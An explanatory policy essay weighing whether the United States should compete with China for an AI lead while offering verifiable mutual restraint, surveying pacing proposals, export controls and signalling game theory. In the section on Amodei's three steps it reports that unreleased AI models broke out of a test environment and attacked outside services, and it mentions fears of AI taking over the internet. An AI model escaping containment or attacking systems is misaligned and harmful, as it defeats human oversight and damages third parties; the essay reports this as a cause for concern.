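# Competing with China for an AI lead while offering restraint

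## What are the two ways to misjudge China, and what is a hedged strategy?

Nearly all the companies that build the most capable AI systems are American or Chinese, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military power. Since October 2022, the US government has tried to hold Chinese developers back with export controls, which are legal limits on selling AI chips, chip-making equipment or computing services to named countries. Meanwhile, American companies have kept building stronger models. Some supporters of this policy also believe that AI could cause a catastrophe if its developers move too fast, because someone misuses it or people lose control of it. They would like both countries to slow down, but do not want the United States to do so alone.

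Under a hedged strategy, the United States and its allies keep building an AI lead while making a standing public offer that states what they will stop or slow if China verifiably does the same. The policy is meant to turn out tolerably well whatever China's leaders intend, since nobody in Washington can be sure of their intentions.

### The entente strategy

The best-known case for an AI lead is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He called his plan an "entente strategy", a name he took from a then-forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Under the plan, a coalition of democracies secures a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, and uses it to set terms for everyone else. To get the lead, the coalition protects its supply chain, scales up quickly,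 and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them.

The coalition then uses AI to build military superiority, which is the stick, and offers more and more countries a share in the benefits of AI in return for their support, which is the carrot. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology abroad. As more countries join, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated, until they too are better off taking the bargain. They give up competing with the democracies, and in exchange they receive the benefits and avoid a fight with a stronger opponent. Amodei presented this as his "current guess" and thought it would take very good judgement to balance the carrot and the stick.

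The entente strategy offers medicine, growth and safety from attack to any state that stops competing, including China, but the coalition does not commit to slowing down in return. The main change in a hedged strategy is that the coalition offers to restrain itself too.

Amodei has a further reason for wanting a lead, which has to do with safety at home. He explained it to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. If the two countries run neck and neck, he said, it makes sense for each to keep pushing, because the economic and military value is so great. A country that is two years ahead could spend six months of that margin making its own systems safe and still be in front. Export controls appeal to him because they widen the margin by slowing the rival, whereas racing faster widens it by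 using up the time for care. He doubted that cooperation with China would achieve much but thought the United States should try. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, puts the target at a lead of 12 to 24 months and holds that talks on safety go best from a position of large advantage. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls it recommends.)

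Critics have attacked the plan since it first appeared. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called it fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. A milder critic, Stefan Bauschard, accepts in *The Race to What?* (2026) that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a "lead" consists of, how a small edge in models becomes military domination, and how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei hopes for. The last question matters most here, and the answer depends on what sort of rival China is.

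### Two errors, and why they pull in opposite directions

Strategists often divide rivals into security seekers, which would accept mutual restraint if they felt safe, and dominance seekers, which would exploit it. This is a simplification, since real governments contain factions and their aims shift as they learn what a technology can do, but it is enough to show what can go wrong.

Suppose China seeks security, but the United States believes it seeks dominance. Washington rejects any talk of restraint, tightens the controls and speeds up AI development. Chinese leaders would have accepted a slower pace, but they see a stronger power trying to get further ahead, so they speed up too. Both countries end up in a race they would rather have avoided, with less time to make the systems safe.

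Now suppose China seeks dominance and the United States thinks it is cautious. Washington slows its companies down, or relaxes the chip controls as a gesture of goodwill. China welcomes this, perhaps signs an agreement, and keeps trying to get ahead. By the time the Americans notice, China has the lead.

The first error is a case of the security dilemma. A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, they arm in reply, and everyone is worse off even though nobody wanted a fight. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), contrasted two accounts of how conflicts grow. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want security, but each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression, and threats make matters worse. The usual example is Europe before 1914. In the deterrence model, one side is expansionist, and concessions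 persuade it that it can safely take more. The usual example is the appeasement of Hitler at Munich in 1938. A frightened state therefore calls for reassurance and an expansionist one for firmness, and either policy backfires when applied to the wrong kind of state. Jervis did not think that either model was right in general. Which one applies depends largely on the other side's intentions, which are hard to see from outside.

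They are hard to see in China's case. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his April testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area. Chan said they want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and the national plans of the past decade suggest the same. He also noted that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about general intelligence, and that China's military has long wanted AI for attack as well as defence.

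Amodei takes a much darker view in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The Chinese Communist Party tops his list of those who might use AI to seize or entrench power. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so he fears that whoever starts this loop first may be very hard to catch.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Chan describes present policy, and a government that cares mostly about factories and hospitals today could change its mind if frontier AI seemed likely to bring military supremacy. Amodei argues mainly from China's capabilities and system of government: it is second in AI, is autocratic, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Even if all of that is true, we still wouldn't know whether its leaders would keep a bargain on restraint.

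China's drive to make its own chips shows that a single piece of behaviour can be weak evidence of a country's intentions. According to figures that Chan cites, domestic chips made up about 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas the American company Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Chan traces the urgency of the drive to American export controls. After losing access to foreign chips, a country would have made its own whether it only wanted a secure supply or meant to overtake the United States. Americans who see the new chip factories as proof of ambition may call for tighter controls, which could make China's drive more urgent and continue the spiral.

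### What a hedged strategy does

A hedged strategy lets policymakers act before they know which error to fear more. If China is security-seeking, the standing offer of restraint gives its leaders a way out of the race, even if Washington misjudged them. If China is dominance-seeking, its leaders will reject the offer or accept it and cheat, but the United States will have kept up its own effort and should still be ahead when it finds out.

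Each half of that reasoning depends on an assumption that may be false. A frightened China will accept an agreement only if it gets assurance, meaning a credible promise that if it complies, the United States will end the pressure or not apply it. Otherwise Chinese leaders may suspect that restraint would keep China in second place. And a lead protects the United States against cheating only if Washington discovers a secret advance in capabilities soon enough to respond.

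Pressure on China can also undermine an offer of restraint. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay proposing an AI slowdown that included coordination with China and asking Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script, as Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The reply shows how easily an offer made alongside a threat can be taken as a threat. It is poor evidence of what China would accept in private, since governments often publicly denounce proposals that they later negotiate.

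Hedged strategies come in three main versions, and a government could combine them.

**Conditional restraint** means holding back on a stated condition, usually that the rival holds back too. The US government might announce that no American company will let AI systems design their own successors without human review, as long as no Chinese company does. Each side can tell what would count as breaking the promise, and the United States gives nothing up until China accepts.

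**Tit-for-tat pacing** needs no agreement. Pacing is deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses the word for a rate of progress that leaves companies time to make their models safe and lets outside evaluators confirm that they have. In the tit-for-tat form, a country sets its own speed by the rival's last observed speed. If China slows, so does the United States, and if China speeds up again, the United States follows. The name comes from a game theory strategy in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. A rival can exploit this approach by hiding its progress, because it then looks slow and the other country slows down in response.

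**Verification talks alongside export controls** start from less trust than the other two. Verification means checking that the other side is keeping its promise, for example by counting chips or inspecting data centres. American and Chinese officials or experts would work out these checks while the controls stay in force, so the United States would keep its main source of pressure until it could exchange it for something reliable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarises a pacing plan close to this version, which calls for coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". But China would have to negotiate under a penalty that it may regard as hostile.

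### How large the lead is now

All three versions assume that the United States has a lead to protect, and the size of that lead limits how much restraint the country can safely offer. Most published estimates of its size compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. This is a rough proxy for comparing the two countries, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American.

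The gap in general ability is about three months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

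The gap looks wider in cybersecurity, here meaning the ability to find and exploit software weaknesses, which is closer to what worries defence planners. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap at six to seven months as of October 2026. The best open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the small difference between their latest figures is little evidence of a trend.

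The true gap could be larger or smaller than any of these numbers, because AI companies have stronger models that they have not released. Raschka points out that private models may have reached the same scores earlier. If American companies are further ahead in private than in public, the lead is bigger than it looks. But Chinese companies can also hold models back. Anthropic observed in May 2026 that they seemed to be moving away from open release and keeping their best work private. If so, the open-weight figures overstate the lead.

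Anthropic cites an analysis that projects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Despite the large US advantage in hardware, US models are so far only months ahead. Chan says China has stayed close through more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

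The margin that Amodei described in 2025 looks optimistic compared with these figures. He imagined a country two years ahead that spends six months on safety. With a three-month lead, the United States would fall behind if it slowed down for six months and China kept going. Even the wider lead in cybersecurity would be nearly gone. The current lead therefore allows very little restraint by the United States alone, and any long slowdown depends on China slowing down too.

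## Who proposes to compete and offer restraint at once, and on what terms?

Since 2025, researchers, former officials and company executives have published proposals for what Washington might offer Beijing while continuing to compete with it. The proposals differ on what the United States would hold back from, what China would have to do, what pressure would continue in the meantime, and what would end the offer. Most are specific about the pressure but vague about the rest.

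### What would slow down

The phrase "pacing the frontier" caught on through an open letter of July 2026. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By automated development they meant AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, and they feared that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The letter did not define the mechanism, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report. The signatories wanted the government to be able to slow AI down, but did not say when or by how much.

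The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposed an "if-then" rule. The government would identify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff from that research into safety work or into spreading existing AI. IFP stressed that AI might still improve much faster under this rule than it does today. The trigger is a level of danger and does not depend directly on China's behaviour, although IFP also wants to avoid putting more cautious countries at a disadvantage.

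Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparation, both for competing with China and for offering restraint. Seven would extend the American lead, partly through tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, to give the country more time and leverage. Six would speed up the development of verification technology. Government and industry would together build prototypes and a data centre designed to be fully verifiable, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation. American officials would also use their existing dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for periods of rapid capability growth. These steps would allow Washington to make an offer quickly, though none of the recommendations is to make one.

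The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, wants an actual slowdown. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an international effort to pace the frontier as part of a broader package of policies. In that scenario, countries coordinate before the United States does much to regulate its own companies. In August 2026, soon after *Plan A* came out, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that the reverse order might be better in practice. The paper, which shares some authors with *Plan A*, proposed starting with rules in the United States and extending them abroad as early as possible.

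They had spent less than a week on the details and called them tentative. The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A looser rule would reserve perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the companies must publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Another would let companies use an AI model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months, from the end of its training. They prefer a cap on risk, as estimated by outside assessors, though it would take longer to prepare. Under that cap, a company might have to keep its contribution to the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster below 1% a month.

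None of these rules would depend on what China does. Lifland and colleagues argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China anyway, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is plausible, but it would do very little to preserve the American lead. A country that relies on copying can still catch up when the leader stops advancing, even if it cannot get far ahead. The effect would also be weaker if Chinese companies make most of their progress through their own research.

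### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is the most prominent attempt to combine a slowdown with competition. Amodei thought that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. Two developments changed his mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, a group of unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He believed that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

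His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and compliance can be verified.

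China limits how far the democracies can slow AI development by themselves. Bauschard quotes the passage in which Amodei agrees with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concluded that the democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects could pull ahead if they slowed down more.

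On the December figures, that limit is about three months in general ability, far short of the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. He needs either a much longer lead or China's agreement, and he asks for both. According to Stan, the essay urged Washington to stop selling China chips and the machines that make them, to act against smugglers, and to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

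The November sequel kept this combination. Amodei outlined a law based on five principles, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also backed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarised Amodei's answer to worries about China as being that the United States has other ways to restrain it and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

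Anthropic has taken some of those precautions without asking anything of China. It put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help develop the next one, and Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If every American company delayed its next model by six weeks, the country would lose nearly half of its three-month lead.

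On December 6, Amodei said he opposed a pause by Anthropic alone or by the American industry alone, but would support a global, verifiable one that included China, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). He thought such a pause very unlikely, and even less likely to last, but worth attempting. He preferred to slow AI down worldwide by other means, including national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

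These terms have two problems. First, export controls and limits on distillation bear mainly on China, so part of what Amodei describes as a worldwide slowdown is pressure on one country. Second, only a week earlier, in the November essay, he had called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", so a Chinese official who read both statements could reasonably wonder which position he was offering. His low expectations explain "infeasible". "Undesirable" is harder to reconcile with his support for a global pause, although one of his reasons for calling a pause undesirable, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, would not apply if those states had stopped too.

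### Offer restraint now, or widen the lead first?

Amodei's company, Anthropic, took a harder line in its May paper on AI leadership in 2028. It asked Washington to tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment, punish distillation and promote exports of American AI. US law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, which is one of the gaps Anthropic wanted to close. The paper cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Anthropic supported safety discussions with Chinese experts "when possible", preferably from a large lead, but did not offer to slow down.

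In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* renewed his call for a coalition of democracies. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so the Chinese Communist Party could not join without changing how it governs. The slowdown he proposed in September was therefore a real change, even though the export controls stayed.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, has made the fullest case for widening the lead first. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, he called his approach "targeted dialogue, maximum pressure". The two governments would discuss only AI safety, not export controls, which Washington would tighten during the talks.

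McGuire thinks Chinese leaders' greatest fear is falling further behind the United States, and that terrorists with AI worry them less. He put China eight months behind, a gap its leaders believe they can close. While they believe that, he argued, they will treat safety talks as a way to get technology and refuse any limit that stops them catching up. Tighter controls could stretch the gap to 18 or 24 months. China would then see American AI as a serious threat and find even modest limits on it attractive. It would also be more likely to keep an agreement, since the United States could use its better models to detect cheating and retaliate.

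This explains why China might want a deal, but not why the United States would still want one. A government two years ahead would have less reason to accept limits than it has today, unless it was seriously worried about its own systems. McGuire's plan also takes time. He offers no restraint while the gap widens, and if dangerous AI arrives within a year or so, as Amodei fears, the talks may not get beyond the opening stage. McGuire says any agreement reached today would be impossible to verify, which is a good reason to fund the kind of work IFP recommends, whatever one thinks of his timing.

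China Books Review's *Before parity*, a commentary from the spring of 2026, is based on almost the opposite prediction. It compares China to the Soviet Union in the nuclear age and concludes that serious talks on control will have to wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. It also warns that the further behind China believes it is, the more reason it has for sabotage. It therefore argues that the United States should use its lead to establish rules before China catches up, and that those rules should bind whichever country is ahead.

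The proposal was prompted by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before others had a similar tool. *Before parity* would require a "defensive catch-up period" like this whenever a new model's abilities cross a defined threshold above the state of the art. China would promise to do the same if one of its models overtook America's. In exchange for Chinese restraint, Washington could also let a negotiated group of important Chinese companies use Mythos to test their code, with Anthropic's engineers running the tests and a cap on use. Closer cooperation would depend on measurable improvements in China's conduct in cyberspace.

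The offer appeals partly because it is modest, since nobody has to inspect a Chinese data centre until China is ahead. But Beijing gives up nothing now by promising what it will do once it leads, and Washington would learn whether the promise was sincere only after China had taken the lead. The catch-up period also gives defenders time but may not slow the research behind the next model. And *Before parity* expects the United States to tighten its chip controls, which China would regard as a breach of the truce that the two presidents reached at Busan in October 2025.

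Brundage and Werner (2025) made an earlier case for seeking an agreement with China now, on the grounds that no lead will last. Their AI Frontiers article, *America First Meets Safety First*, recommended a "dual-track strategy" of competition and cooperation. They accepted that export controls had slowed China's progress, but thought that China would have very powerful AI sooner or later, even if it never equalled America's, because it has plenty of skilled engineers and Washington cannot keep computing power from it indefinitely. A tenfold increase in computing power also brings much less than a tenfold increase in performance, so America's advantage in chips is worth less than it seems. If China will have very powerful AI anyway, it makes little sense to put off an agreement until the United States has an unrivalled lead.

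Brundage and Werner propose that Washington reassure Beijing that it does not mean to undermine the Party's authority. If Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat to their rule, they might cut corners on safety or even go to war. American officials could hardly give that reassurance while joining Amodei's coalition, which he hopes will contain and outcompete the regimes that stay committed to repression. Brundage and Werner also want each country to be able to verify the other's commitments, probably by tracking the use of computing power, but they do not specify what either should commit to.

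### Which of these are standing offers?

| Proposal | What the US would offer | Condition | Pressure meanwhile | What would end the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, late 2026 | A slowdown within the US lead, or a full pause if all join | For a pause, China takes part and others can verify it | Tighter controls on chips and equipment | For the slowdown, the risk of losing the lead |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Safety talks with Chinese experts | Best with a large US lead | Tighter controls, action on distillation | No restraint to withdraw |
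| McGuire | Safety talks now, perhaps modest limits later | A much wider US lead | "Maximum pressure" through export controls | Not stated |
| *Before parity* (China Books Review) | A defensive catch-up period, and supervised use of Mythos | China promises the same if it leads | Probably stricter chip controls | Not stated, but closer ties depend on cyber conduct |
| Brundage and Werner | Reassurance, and commitments still to be negotiated | Both sides can verify them | Continued competition | Not stated |
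| IFP | Joint guidelines and work on verification | Slowing down depends on a danger threshold | Tighter controls on chips and equipment | No restraint to withdraw |
| Lifland and colleagues | A slowdown at home, then an international one | None at first | Less American technology to copy or steal | Limits change with measured capabilities |

Only two of the proposals come close to a standing offer. In his December statement, Amodei specified a pause, on the condition that it be global and verifiable. But he did not say how long the pause should last, what would count as verification, or what would happen to the chip controls if China agreed. *Before parity* is clearer about reciprocity, since it would apply the same rule to both countries, but it leaves the threshold and the length of the wait to negotiators.

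McGuire, Anthropic's May paper, and Brundage and Werner mainly propose talks. So does the Center for American Progress, which drew up five aims for a US-China meeting planned for September 2026. The two governments would set up an emergency line, agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, form a working group on pacing, and issue a joint presidential statement. They would also commit to publishing their latest research on keeping AI under control. This last aim is the closest to a concrete exchange, and it might be worth doing even if China did not reciprocate, because safer Chinese models would benefit Americans too. Lifland and colleagues instead propose unilateral restraint, in which the US would start slowing down without waiting for China's answer but would invite China to join.

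All these proposals also share a practical weakness. A company can promise to hold back its own models, and a think tank can draft terms, but only the US government can make an offer on behalf of the whole American industry, and in September its most senior figures were arguing against a slowdown.

### Objections from both sides

A day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump responded that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. Bessent had made a more practical objection on September 8: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

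Bessent's objection is strong against an American pause that China can ignore, but much weaker against a conditional offer, because the United States would not pause until China had agreed to pause too. His objection rests on a prediction about China, and the United States could test it by making the offer, without giving up much. Bessent may still be right. China might refuse, or agree and then cheat, but a refusal would leave the United States about where it is now.

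Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, saw two ways to win at AI: owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or being first to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought Amodei's plan endangers both. Outside inspections, tests before release and the power to withdraw a model do not suit models that anyone can download and modify, and China already leads in those. Leavy noted that users had downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months.

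A promise of Chinese reciprocity does not fully answer him, because the first two of Amodei's steps would bind American companies before China had agreed to anything. Part of the answer is that companies can slow research without slowing the spread of AI. IFP would steer resources towards new uses of existing models, and Lifland and colleagues would reserve most computing power for customers. Neither measure would do much for American open-weight models. Mowshowitz's view that the United States has room for reasonable precautions does not settle the matter either, because much depends on how long they last.

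Other critics think that insisting on a lead makes the offer hollow. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy whom Stan quotes, complained that Amodei seeks to slow China down and openly tries to widen the American lead while accepting that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and would threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Bauschard worries that an overwhelming American lead could convince Beijing that it was running out of time and should act instead of negotiating. He cites a 2025 warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent.

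Amodei's reasoning implies that only a country with some lead can safely slow down while it waits for evidence that the other side has done the same. McGuire would add that a China far behind has the most to gain from limits on American AI. The United States can also show good faith without giving up its lead. Shortly before Amodei's essay, China's state broadcaster asked in a post why the United States did not first subject its own companies to third-party audits. Many observers took the post as a signal of Beijing's conditions for talks. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators is a step towards such audits, and it does not depend on China's actions.

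These replies justify having a lead during negotiations, but they leave out what China would get for complying, and the critics are largely right on that point. In his November summary of his plan, Amodei keeps the export controls in place during coordination with China and names no point at which they would loosen. McGuire rules out discussing the controls in the talks. *Before parity* at least offers Chinese companies something they could use, and its catch-up rule does not depend on the United States always being ahead. A fuller offer would specify which controls Washington would relax, after how long, and on what evidence of Chinese restraint.

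## Does a hedge do better when China's intentions are unknown?

Whether a hedge is worth choosing depends on how much it gives up against each kind of rival. The following example uses invented numbers, and a higher score means a better outcome for the United States.

| US policy | If China seeks security | If China seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Compete only | 40 | 60 |
| One-sided restraint | 90 | 0 |
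| Hedge | 80 | 50 |

Competing alone and one-sided restraint each do badly against one kind of rival, while the hedge comes second in both columns. If China would accept the offer, the hedge does worse than restraint because the United States keeps investing in a lead it doesn't need. If China never meant to accept, the hedge does worse than competing alone because the United States spends time on the offer.

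Let p be the probability that China seeks security. A policy's expected payoff is the average of its two scores, weighted by these odds:

- Compete only: 40p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 20p
- One-sided restraint: 90p
- Hedge: 80p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 30p

The hedge beats competing when p is above 0.2, and it beats one-sided restraint when p is below about 0.83. At even odds it scores 65, against 50 for competing and 45 for restraint. With these numbers, an official who puts p at 0.3 and a colleague who puts it at 0.8 should both choose the hedge, even though they disagree sharply about China.

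### If China does not believe the offer

Most of the hedge's advantage comes from the score of 80, which it earns only if a security-seeking China believes the offer and slows down. If Chinese leaders think the offer is a trick, perhaps because they find the export controls more convincing, the score might fall to 45, barely better than competing alone. The hedge's expected payoff would then be 50 − 5p, which beats competing only if p is above 0.67 and beats restraint only if p is below about 0.53. No value of p meets both conditions, so the hedge is never the best option.

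The hedge still looks good by the standard of regret, which is the gap between a policy's score and the best score that any policy on the list would have achieved against the same rival. A cautious official might choose the policy whose worst regret is smallest, which doesn't require estimating p. Even if China disbelieves the offer, the hedge's worst regret is 45, compared with 50 for competing only and 60 for one-sided restraint.

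Calling hedging "robust" could mean that it is the best choice across a wide range of beliefs about China, or only that it avoids the largest regret. If China doesn't believe the offer of restraint, only the second claim holds, and only if one-sided restraint is among the options. Senior American officials have shown no interest in that policy. Without it, the best available score against a security-seeking China drops from 90 to 45. The worst regret is then 5 for competing and 10 for the hedge, so minimising the worst regret favours competing.

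China may also be unsure whether to believe the offer. Let q be the chance that a security-seeking China believes it. The hedge's score against such a China then averages 45 + 35q. If p is 0.5, the hedge beats competing when q is above about one in seven. If p is 0.3, q has to be above one half. So the more an official distrusts China, the more credible the offer has to be to be worth making.

### Offers that reveal intentions

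So far p has stayed fixed, but China's answer to an offer could change it. Washington can learn about China's intentions from an offer only if a security-seeking state would accept it and a dominance-seeking state would either refuse it or accept it and then visibly break its terms.

Suppose p starts at 0.5, and that a security-seeking China would accept the offer 80% of the time and a dominance-seeking China 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, acceptance raises p to about 0.89 and refusal lowers it to about 0.18. With the original scores, restraint is best above 0.83 and competing is best below 0.2, so either answer should change American policy. If a dominance-seeking China would instead accept 70% of the time, acceptance raises p only to 0.53 and refusal lowers it only to 0.40, so Washington should keep hedging either way.

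In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) worked out when an informative offer exists. His main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He developed the model in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) presented a version with simple numbers and tested it in a laboratory.

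Two states meet twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Each state is either a security-seeker or a dominance-seeker, and knows its own type but not the other's. Either type gets −1 if it cooperates while the other state defects, and 0 if both defect. A security-seeker gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it defects while the other cooperates, whereas a dominance-seeker gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it defects while the other cooperates. The payoffs in the first meeting are multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake then compared with the second meeting. For AI, the first meeting might concern a limit on one kind of research and the second a general slowdown.

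Let t be each state's initial trust, the probability it gives to the other being a security-seeker. A dominance-seeker might cooperate at first to exploit its partner later. This trick gains it 2t on average, since it works only on a security-seeker. But the dominance-seeker loses α in the first meeting, because it either passes up a chance to exploit its partner or is itself exploited. If α is greater than 2t, the trick loses more than it gains on average.

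A security-seeker runs the same risk of exploitation as a dominance-seeker but gains more when cooperation works. If t is below one half, it will take the risk as long as the stakes, α, are less than 2t/(1 − 2t). If t is one half or more, it will take the risk at any stakes. When the stakes are between the dominance-seeker's limit and the security-seeker's, only security-seekers cooperate, so the first meeting reveals each side's type. At lower stakes, dominance-seekers have a reason to pretend to be security-seekers. At higher stakes, even security-seekers are afraid to cooperate.

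The upper limit is always above the lower one, so the right stakes always exist. Kydd concluded that security-seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". This is a strong reply to offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another. But the range can be narrow. If t is one in three, α can be from 0.67 to 2. If t is one in ten, α has to be between 0.2 and 0.25. A small misjudgement would then either scare off an honest partner or attract a dishonest one.

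The laboratory results suggest this is a real problem. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play the game for small sums of money, with trust set at one-third, one-half or two-thirds. As the model predicts, pairs of security-seekers cooperated most in the second meeting when the first had intermediate stakes. Security-seekers made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, but they cooperated less often at the highest stakes.

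But cooperation was much rarer than the theory predicted. When the chance of facing a security-seeker was one in three, pairs of security-seekers failed to cooperate in the second meeting 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments, but the experiment's conditions favoured the theory. Unlike American and Chinese leaders, the players knew the exact odds that they faced a security-seeker and saw each other's moves perfectly.

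A first offer to China should therefore be modest, but it should require China to give up something it would want if it sought dominance. A hotline for AI incidents might be useful in an emergency, but China would give up almost nothing by agreeing to one, so its agreement would be weak evidence of its intentions. A long global pause would be much better evidence if China accepted and visibly complied, but a China that sought security might refuse for fear that the United States would cheat. A limited restriction on one kind of AI research, with some inspection, fits Kydd's model better.

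### When the rival is catching up

In Kydd's model, neither state grows stronger over time. But a rising state has an extra reason to behave well while it is weak, because it can avoid opposition now and pursue its aims later. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which had done little to challenge the American-led order. A China with hostile aims would also have cooperated then, because cooperation let its economy keep growing without American containment.

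*Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder, 2019) offers a possible remedy. It models a declining power that uses limited containment short of war. If a rising state will face some opposition however it behaves, it gains less by pretending to be friendly, so a hostile state is more likely to show its aims early. Cooperation then becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, this evidence is strong enough to dissuade the declining power from a preventive war (an attack meant to stop a rival before it grows stronger), even during a large shift in power. The drawback is some competition between states whose goals are compatible. Yoder's later article adds that after a large shift, cooperation often still doesn't fully distinguish friendly states from hostile ones.

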